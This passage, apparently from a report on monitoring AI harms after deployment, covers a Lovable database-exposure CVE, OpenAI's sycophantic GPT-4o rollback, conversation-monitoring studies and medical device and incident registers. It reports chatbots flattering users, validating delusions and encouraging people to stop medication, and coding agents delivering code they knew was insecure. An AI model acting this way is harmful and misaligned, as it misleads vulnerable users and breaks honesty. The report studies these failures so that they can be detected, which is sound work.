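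Those numbers don't give a rate of exposure, because search engines list only some apps and many owners want their apps to be public. Red Access also has a commercial interest in the problem. But its researchers identified a likely shared cause. Some of the services made new apps public unless the owner changed a setting.

### One builder's default in 170 projects

In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, looked at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer altered a request that the site sent to its database and could then read the whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses.

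Many Lovable projects let the visitor's browser query the database directly. This is safe only if the database has *row-level security*, rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. For example, an online shop should let customers see only their own orders. Linkable's database lacked such a rule for its users.

Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes a script that tested 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. It opened each home page, recorded the requests to outside databases and changed them to retrieve all the data. This worked in 170 projects (10.3%), through 303 access points. Some of these access points returned names, phone numbers, payment details or passwords for other services.

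The true share may have been higher, since the script looked only at home pages and did not log in. The measured share can't be compared with the 91% from Deng and colleagues, because the script tested for one type of flaw, while they read all of each app's code and looked for every type.

The 170 projects had different owners and purposes, but they received a single CVE because Lovable, the tool that built them, is listed as the faulty product. The record, which GCVE (2025) republishes, covers Lovable up to April 15, 2025 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Pooling the projects by generator let one investigation describe a fault in many programs. But the record doesn't list the affected projects, so owners couldn't find it by searching for their own app's name.

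Lovable disputes the CVE, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That may be what the contract says, but many of these customers had never heard of row-level security. A platform that chooses the default settings can prevent the mistake for all of them.

### Repairing programs that are all different

A builder can begin by fixing the generator so that new programs are safer. Deng and colleagues tested ways to do this by recreating the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen and asking an AI agent for the same features again. They ran each setting 210 times:

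| Setting | Runs that repeated the flaw |
|---|---|
| Short, non-expert request | 25.7% |
| Same request to a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Agent given extra security guidance | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Detailed instructions may have done harm because the agent followed them too literally. A builder could remove more than half of these repeated flaws by adding the security guidance for every customer, but no setting removed them all. Across the experiment, in about a fifth of the runs that repeated a flaw, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway.

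Finding faults in programs that already exist requires scanning them. Shared features make this easier. Zhao points out that someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written project can search for it in thousands of others. Attackers can do the same. Some programs also carry something like a batch number. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) found that Lovable's projects started from templates dated May 6 and May 12, 2026. If one template had a fault, Lovable could look for the projects that used it.

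A scan must test whether a project's protections work. In April 2025 Lovable released a security scanner that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a project had any row-level security rule. A shop with a rule that let everyone read every order would have passed. Repairs also need testing. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, it restricted logged-in users, but anyone who removed the login details from a request could still read the data and even add a record marked "paid".

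The builder then has to reach the owners. Suppose it hosts 100,000 apps, of which 10,000 expose private data. Its scanner finds 90% of the faulty apps, 80% of those owners read the warning, and half of those who read it successfully repair their apps. That fixes 3,600 apps and leaves 6,400 exposed. If the scanner also flags 5% of the 90,000 sound apps, another 4,500 owners get a false warning. The builder could protect more people by immediately blocking public access to every flagged app, but that would also shut out the users of those 4,500 sound apps.

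Warnings also require someone to pass on the addresses of the exposed apps. Lovable and Base44, another app builder, told Axios that Red Access had not given them the addresses needed to investigate. Some of the exposed apps went offline after their owners learned of the problem, so direct warnings can work quickly. Palmer wrote to Lovable about its flaw on March 21, 2025, and published the CVE on May 29 because the company had still not told users or properly fixed the flaw.

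### When nobody maintains the program

Half of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected had development histories of 8.4 days or less, and two-thirds had histories of 30 days or less. Some may have been new when the team found them, but many owners probably build an app, put it online and stop working on it. Researchers continue to find flaws in the packages it uses after that.

A builder that hosts an abandoned app can still restrict access to it or take it offline. It can't do this for a program that runs only on the owner's phone or on a computer the builder doesn't control. A CVE with the "unsupported-when-assigned" tag would warn users of a public program, but it wouldn't fix the fault.

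Owners who can't program can now ask an AI tool to make the repair. A useful warning would therefore include a prompt to paste into the tool and a simple test to confirm that the repair worked. The test is essential because an AI repair can introduce a flaw. This approach works only while the owner still has the code and can be reached.

### What AI companies accept as a report

Someone who finds a fault that starts in the generator needs to tell the company behind it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, while 40% offered payment for valid reports. 18% of vendors mentioned AI-specific problems. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned such problems and 8% had no channel.

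Policies that do mention AI tend to accept familiar security flaws and exclude bad answers:

| Problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Hidden instructions that take over a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting a model to ignore its safety rules (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
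| Invented information (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors often said that the problems they excluded were expected behaviour or had no clear effect on security. Five vendors excluded problems that researchers couldn't reproduce reliably. This rule makes sense for ordinary software, where the same input should usually cause the same failure, but it works badly for generators. In the invented investigation of Ruth's fall, 23% of re-runs produced a faulty program, so a company that tried her request once would probably see nothing wrong. Under a better rule, researchers would report the number of failures in a stated number of runs.

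Some companies take reports of unsafe behaviour through a separate channel, so a report excluded from a security programme may still be read. But when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors, they found that the policies dealt mainly with technical flaws, while most of the incidents concerned content that AI systems had produced.

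## What has monitoring AI behaviour in conversations found?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have been honest. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon posted examples online, including answers that encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The conversations were all different, but the complaints were similar enough to suggest that the update was the cause.

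OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched usage and user feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act this quickly because every ChatGPT conversation depends on a model that the company controls, unlike programs already on people's phones. But restoring the old version did not help people who had already acted on a bad answer.

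### What OpenAI's checks had missed

During training, a model writes responses, software scores them using several *reward signals*, and the training process makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

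Before release, the results of OpenAI's usual automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. A/B tests can compare two generators very well, but this one mainly measured whether people were pleased, which favours a sycophantic model.

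### Why users noticed so quickly

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) explain why this fault was easy to detect. It seemed to affect all kinds of users, and anyone could demonstrate it with a screenshot, which was often funny or alarming enough for others to share. Likes and reposts on Twitter then gave a rough count of how many people had noticed it.

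At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives and partners who had developed "spiritual delusions", apparently encouraged by ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun weeks before the April update, so the update could not fully explain them and reversing it would not end them. Dai and colleagues suggest that these cases also led to less action because Reddit threads and magazine articles presented them as individual stories, which are weaker evidence of a pattern than thousands of similar posts. Reports of a fault that affects few people, or develops over many conversations, are unlikely to spread on social media in the same way.

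### Collecting reports on purpose

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, a permanent system for collecting reports of bad experiences with one AI product. People affected by the product send in reports, the organisation running the system combines them over time, and certain patterns lead to action. A report about ChatGPT might include the conversation and a note about what went wrong. Relatives could also send reports, which matters because a person with a delusion may not recognise it.

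What the organisation can do about a problem depends on its relationship to the product:

| Who runs the system | Example | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Restore an earlier version | It may ignore or hide what it finds |
| A customer | A hospital whose doctors use AI to write notes | Change how staff use the product and tell the developer | It can't correct the product itself |
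| An outside body | A government agency or charity | Publicise the problem or take legal action | It knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

Collecting reports achieves little if nobody looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from analysing them together. By contrast, the US government's vaccine reporting system, VAERS, exists to find patterns, and investigators first spotted several vaccine side effects there.

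Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no AI product with a widely used system of this kind. They acknowledge that such a system could receive too few reports or be flooded by an organised campaign.

### Testing which users are harmed most

Reports can also show whether a product harms some groups more than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Its test updates after every report. Unlike MaxSPRT, the test used for vaccines, it doesn't require investigators to set a limit in advance on how long monitoring will run.

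Suppose people over 70 make up 10% of a chatbot's users, and investigators want to know whether they send more than 20% of the reports, twice their share of users. The test uses a score that starts at 1. In a simplified version, each report multiplies the score by 1.8 if it comes from someone over 70 and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If exactly 20% of reports come from people over 70, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score is not expected to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most one in 200, however often the investigators look. If they test ten groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

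If 15 of the first 30 reports come from people over 70, the score is 1.8¹⁵ × 0.8¹⁵, or about 237, and the investigators have a signal. The full method adjusts the multipliers as reports arrive.

Older people might be more willing to report harm. Investigators can allow for this by assuming a limit on how much more willing they are. If people over 70 send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their risk is at least 2 / 1.25, or 1.6, times the average.

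Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex. One version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which VAERS had received by March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, by May 8. The researchers already knew that myocarditis was the harm to look for, and they could estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated. An outside body monitoring a chatbot usually wouldn't know how many users are in a given group, such as people over 70.

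### Watching what people post

Public posts can provide some evidence even without a reporting system. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Software found recurring topics, and a language model labelled the posts that belonged to each. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support became steadily more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, as did posts about feeling attached to it.

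The researchers then tested whether someone watching at the time could have noticed. Their monitoring method limits false alarms in much the same way as the test for groups. It would have raised an alert about therapy posts on October 29, 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

The alert depended on a good definition of the topic. With a definition based only on posts up to March 2023, the method never raised an alert. The researchers also chose the topic in hindsight. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, but it is unclear whether anyone would have thought them worth monitoring.

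More posts about therapy don't necessarily mean more harm. Dai and colleagues found that 20% of therapy posts included a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated. OpenAI also introduced other features in the same period, including memory and a new voice mode, so the researchers don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise.

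Users' posts showed how much emotional support and companionship from ChatGPT mattered to some people. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. Over the next week, at least 30% of the complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment. An earlier study of ChatGPT usage had found that only 1.9% of messages were about companionship or social or emotional issues.

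### How companies search conversations

AI companies can look for harm in the conversations they hold without waiting for reports or posts, but they can't read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages.

Anthropic's system for analysing conversations without having staff read them, introduced in *Clio* (2024), uses AI models for most of the work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes the main steps:

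1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software clusters similar descriptions, and a model summarises each cluster.
3. The system discards clusters with few conversations or users, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5 and looks for personal details that remain.

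Clio can reveal uses and problems that nobody thought to look for. But its third step can hide a rare harm, because it might discard a cluster of 49 conversations in which the same thing went wrong. By comparison, three reports can be enough to flag a drug. Companies that want to find rare harms therefore also use *classifiers*, models that check each conversation for a particular problem.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

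In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Decoder converted them into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
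| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The same percentages of today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others. But OpenAI has changed its models since October 2025, and warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

OpenAI also warned that detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms. Suppose 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so counting everyone it flagged would give more than double the true rate. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its detection methods, so outsiders can't correct its figures for these errors.

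OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory responses in these conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure measures how often the model followed the company's own guidelines, and doesn't show whether users fared better. The clinicians who helped judge the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Some risks become clear only over several messages. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise these risks. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they might not detect a slowly developing delusion.

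### Anthropic's study of weakened judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might weaken people's judgement. They used Clio and a set of classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. A larger model then used a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe", to rate how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions.

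| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

In a typical severe case, a user suspected that relatives or government agents were following them, and Claude repeatedly confirmed the suspicion. Some users ended relationships because of such beliefs. Others immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

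A researcher checked the classifiers by rating 50 conversations on seven scales. The larger model gave the same rating as the researcher 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Even errors of one level can distort the count of severe cases when those cases are rare. For example, if 6,000 conversations are truly moderate and 1,000 are truly severe, a model that mistakes 10% of each group for the other will report 1,500 severe conversations instead of 1,000.

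A sample of 50 is also too small to measure rare false alarms. Even if the model had wrongly rated none of them as severe, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three, about 80 times the 0.076% rate of severe cases that the study reported. The first model made the reported rate too low. In a separate test, it removed about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe. If it missed the same share of severe cases in the main study, the rate should be about 0.086%.

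Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to weaken their judgement, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations, and one that trained its model on the ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

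Problems became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

These results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted users per week and Anthropic counted conversations. If someone has 20 conversations in a week and one shows signs of a delusion, OpenAI would count that person as an affected user, while Anthropic would count one affected conversation out of 20.

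### Distress is not the same as harm

OpenAI's estimates can't show whether ChatGPT caused harm, because they don't include a comparison with how often similar people show signs of distress without using it. People may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress, and some may feel better afterwards.

Weekly figures also don't show how long the distress lasts. The 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania might be largely the same people every week or mostly new ones. If they are mostly new, the total over a year would be many times larger.

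A randomised trial would have a comparison group, but if it had 3,000 chatbot users, only about two would show signs of psychosis or mania in any week at OpenAI's rate. Large A/B tests could do better, but companies would repeat OpenAI's mistake if they measured only ratings and didn't also ask people weeks later how they were.

The most serious outcomes usually happen outside the conversation. A user who stops writing may have recovered, gone to hospital or switched to another chatbot. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could not follow a person from one to the next. Their counts of actual harm are probably too low, since many people who regret following advice never return to say so.

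Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of "AI psychosis" cases were in people having their first episode of psychosis. To tell whether these people are especially vulnerable to chatbots, researchers would need to know what share of the centre's other psychosis patients were also having a first episode. If that share were also about 60%, the finding would not be evidence of a special vulnerability.

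Other researchers have studied the conversations of people known to have had delusions. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that chatbots frequently reinforced those users' beliefs. This is evidence about how a chatbot might contribute to a delusion, but it can't show how often that happens, because the researchers selected people who already had delusions.

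Lawsuits may reveal more cases. A court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and lawyers plan to file more, according to OpenAI. As with the HIV drug tenofovir, a rise in reports during litigation would not by itself show that harm had become more common.

### Who should be able to see the conversations?

AI companies decide what to measure in their users' conversations and which results to publish. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy until after the GPT-4o episode. Researchers with access to the data could ask questions that a company had overlooked, check its error rates and apply the same definitions to several companies' products. Outsiders can also find failures in safeguards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covered a report on one such failure.

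One argument against letting outsiders read conversations is that it would expose to more people things that users might tell only a chatbot. A worker interviewed for the Pulitzer Center article compared the job to reading people's diaries. If users expected outsiders to read their conversations, some might stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot could not direct them to help.

Removing names isn't enough to protect people's privacy, since the details of someone's illness or divorce may identify them. Summaries carry risks too. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from the kind of summaries that Clio produces. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details could get through several of its safeguards if the safeguards all fail in the same way. It also notes that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member.

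In one possible compromise, outside researchers would supply a classifier, and the company would run it on its own computers and release only the totals. Sharma and colleagues have published their classification instructions, so other companies could already try them. Researchers would still need to read some conversations to check for errors, but they could read only those of users who had agreed.

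Totals would not show what happened to people afterwards. To find out, researchers would have to link conversations to health records, which requires knowing who the users are. If a million ChatGPT users agreed to this, about 700 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week at OpenAI's rate, enough for a useful follow-up study. But the number would probably be lower, because people with paranoid delusions are unlikely to agree.

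## What have registers of AI incidents and medical devices been able to show?

Outsiders can't read most companies' conversation logs, but they can consult public registers of harm. The FDA's database of medical device problems, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), is among the most formal. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants, and it now also covers devices that use AI.

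### 943 reports, mostly about a few products

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for reports on the roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Their final dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. A bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319, most of them about misidentified organisms, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor accounts for 275, mainly about incorrect readings. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own table the four largest product types account for 82%.

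These two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, and the manufacturers of these two may report more diligently. Many of the glucose monitor reports described mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip. A hospital monitoring platform called WAVE had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that had failed to reach the right people.

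Many reports lack basic facts, and reports on AI devices lack them more often than reports on devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The category of a report can also mislead. Manufacturers filed two reports as deaths, both involving the glucose monitor, but neither gave any reason to think the device had contributed. After a heart-scan analysis missed a patient's disease, the manufacturer reported an injury but later found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

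By July 2025 the totals had grown to 1,247 devices and 1,852 reports. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had GPT-4.1 categorise the reports again without seeing the manufacturers' choices. Its category (death, injury or malfunction) differed from the manufacturer's in 119 of 1,841 reports. Manufacturers had filed five of these as deaths, but all four human reviewers agreed that three of the five were malfunctions. The model also attributed events to defective parts more often than manufacturers did. This was largely because many complaints about poor ultrasound images came from a broken probe, which shows that a report on an "AI device" may have nothing to do with the AI.

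### Faults that no single report can describe

Babic and colleagues give an example of why a form about one patient can't capture some of the most important faults in AI. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This can't be called a malfunction, because the device allowed for a 20% chance of it. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated.

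Babic and colleagues name three more problems. In *concept drift*, the relationship between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes after the device goes on sale. In *covariate shift*, the patients themselves change, as when a hospital uses a device developed with younger men on older men. An *unstable* device gives very different results for two medically similar patients. They suggest that manufacturers help detect such problems by sending the FDA an update every three months on how their devices perform and where hospitals use them.

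That would suit a device that makes thousands of comparable predictions, because a hospital can check the predictions against diagnoses. The results of 100 different reminder programs are harder to compare.

### Recalls and clinical evidence

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. Devices with a published clinical study had the lowest recall rate:

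| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The difference shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The researchers still counted this as evidence of a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

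Hardware, which can fail in ways unrelated to AI, was a much stronger predictor of recall. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. The adjusted risk of recall was 4.45 times as high for the combined devices (interval 1.92 to 10.66).

Ren and colleagues also searched for safety notices from 18 European countries. They found neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some reports or notices because they searched by device and manufacturer name.

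Registers are often hard to search because devices aren't named or labelled consistently. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) compared what 20 regulators make available. Most didn't label AI devices, and a product could have different names in different countries. Regulators usually keep approvals, harms and recalls in separate databases, some of which are closed to the public. Britain's public register doesn't name individual devices. To find AI devices, Ong and colleagues started with ones they already knew and then looked for others in the same product classes. That method wouldn't work for programs that have neither a name nor a product class.

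### Very little evidence on generative devices

Most of these reports involve devices that measure or classify something, and a given version should normally return the same result for the same input. The studies provide almost no evidence about generative AI. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports the maker's claim that UpDoc, which helps adults manage their insulin, is the first cleared device with a language model that communicates with patients. The FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), about five months after Li and colleagues' data end.

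Studies in clinics have provided better evidence than registers. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics whose staff used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%), and 67 of these made it into the final notes. In 118 visits, however, the model's advice fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference between groups in how often treatment failed within 14 days. The researchers knew the total number of visits, so they could calculate rates, and they could count benefits as well as harms.

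The FDA has asked for views on how to monitor generative devices, including the general-purpose models that some are built on. Comments are due by October 19, 2026 (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The options include two that don't depend on anyone filing a report: repeating the tests a device passed before release, and having independent clinicians review samples of its real conversations (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*).

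### How news stories become incident counts

Outside medicine, the best-known AI incident registers rely mainly on press reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains how two of them work.

Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote about it. 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of the submissions, so submissions could fall if a few of them lost interest.

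The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It takes groups of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards that could lead to incidents, and everything else. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Articles about the same event may become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart.

Totals from AI incident registers can vary greatly with the counting method. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for the United States, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The estimate was so high mostly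 because two entries described problems affecting many users or chatbots.

Most harms never reach an incident database. Somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to meet the database's definition. If half of all cases passed each of these six steps, only one in 64 would appear. Ruth's fall would probably fail the second step, because her doctor would blame the tablet. Journalists also favour dramatic, novel cases, especially those in English-speaking countries, and their interest changes over time. A count based on press reports can therefore double while the harm stays the same. It also isn't a rate, because it doesn't include exposure.

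### Six phases borrowed from epidemics

Public health agencies also have to act on late and incomplete reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapted their methods to place each type of AI incident in one of six phases:

| Phase | What is happening |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and their rate is very low |
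| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are increasing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate is stable but high |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents infrequent and mild |

The method corrects the count for delay, media attention and exposure. Suppose a database has eight self-driving incidents from last month, and usually only 40% of incidents appear in it this soon. Correcting for delay gives 20 incidents. If months with this much news coverage usually bring 1.6 times as many reports, dividing by 1.6 gives 12.5. Dividing by 5 million miles driven gives 2.5 incidents per million miles. The researchers then choose a phase based on how far the result is above or below its long-run average and whether it has been rising over three months.

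### Self-driving cars against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to state how many miles their cars have driven. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare these much more complete records with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

The two series barely matched. Their correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. Shifting the press series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised it only to 0.20, which could still be chance. When the researchers assigned phases separately from each source, they got the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two sources achieve:

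κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Zero would mean no agreement beyond chance, and 1 complete agreement. The paper bases these figures on 85 months, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its service. Its reported collisions, previously six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But the press-based series averaged more incidents in the following six months than in the previous six, though the difference was not significant. Someone relying only on press reports might have concluded that the suspension had failed.

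The comparison is somewhat unfair to the press, because California's reports include minor bumps, while the AI Incident Database covers other places and other kinds of problem. One of its 75 incidents involved the Waze app directing drivers towards wildfires. A good record of serious incidents would not necessarily rise and fall with the number of minor collisions, but it would still be a poor substitute for a collision count. People use the database as that substitute when they treat more incidents as evidence of more dangerous cars.

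The corrections were also incomplete. The mileage data began in December 2020, so the researchers used raw counts for earlier months, and they did not adjust for media attention in this case. Slightly raising one threshold reduced the share of months classed as "endemic and unmitigated" from 30% to 10%.

### Did expert judgement do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone are inadequate and that experts should decide the phase, using the models as one source of evidence. Their results support the first conclusion, at least for this database, but they didn't properly test the second.

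To show what experts could add, the researchers read the incident reports themselves and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. The breaks in the collision data closest to the two Cruise dates came six and two months earlier, in December 2021 and August 2023. But the researchers had also analysed the collision data, and it is impossible to know how much that influenced their reading of the reports.

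They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mainly reflect changes in miles driven. An expert who starts from that assumption would miss a faulty software update. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning identified changes in deployment, not risk.

In a fairer test, several experts who had never seen the collision data would each assign phases from the press reports alone. Researchers could then measure how often the experts agreed with one another and with the mandatory record.

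### Counting deepfakes by the popularity of software

Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on GitHub as a proxy for exposure. They halved each star's weight every two years, so 10,000 stars from 2021 counted as 5,000 in 2023.

An analysis of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022. The increase remained when several settings were changed, including how quickly stars lost their weight. But stars measure interest in free software, mostly among programmers. If people switched to paid face-swapping websites, use could grow quickly without adding stars, and the estimated risk per star would rise even if each use was no riskier than before.

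A more detailed version of the analysis makes the most recent months look less alarming. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the risk had really returned to normal.

Under the six-phase rules, the period since March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They may be right, but the new label reflects their view of deepfake policy more than the incident data.

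### A simpler way to classify trends

Mengesha and colleagues compare only two periods, usually consecutive years. Analysts first define the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm and the timeframe. They then estimate the trends in use and in harm per use:

| | Use is rising | Use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
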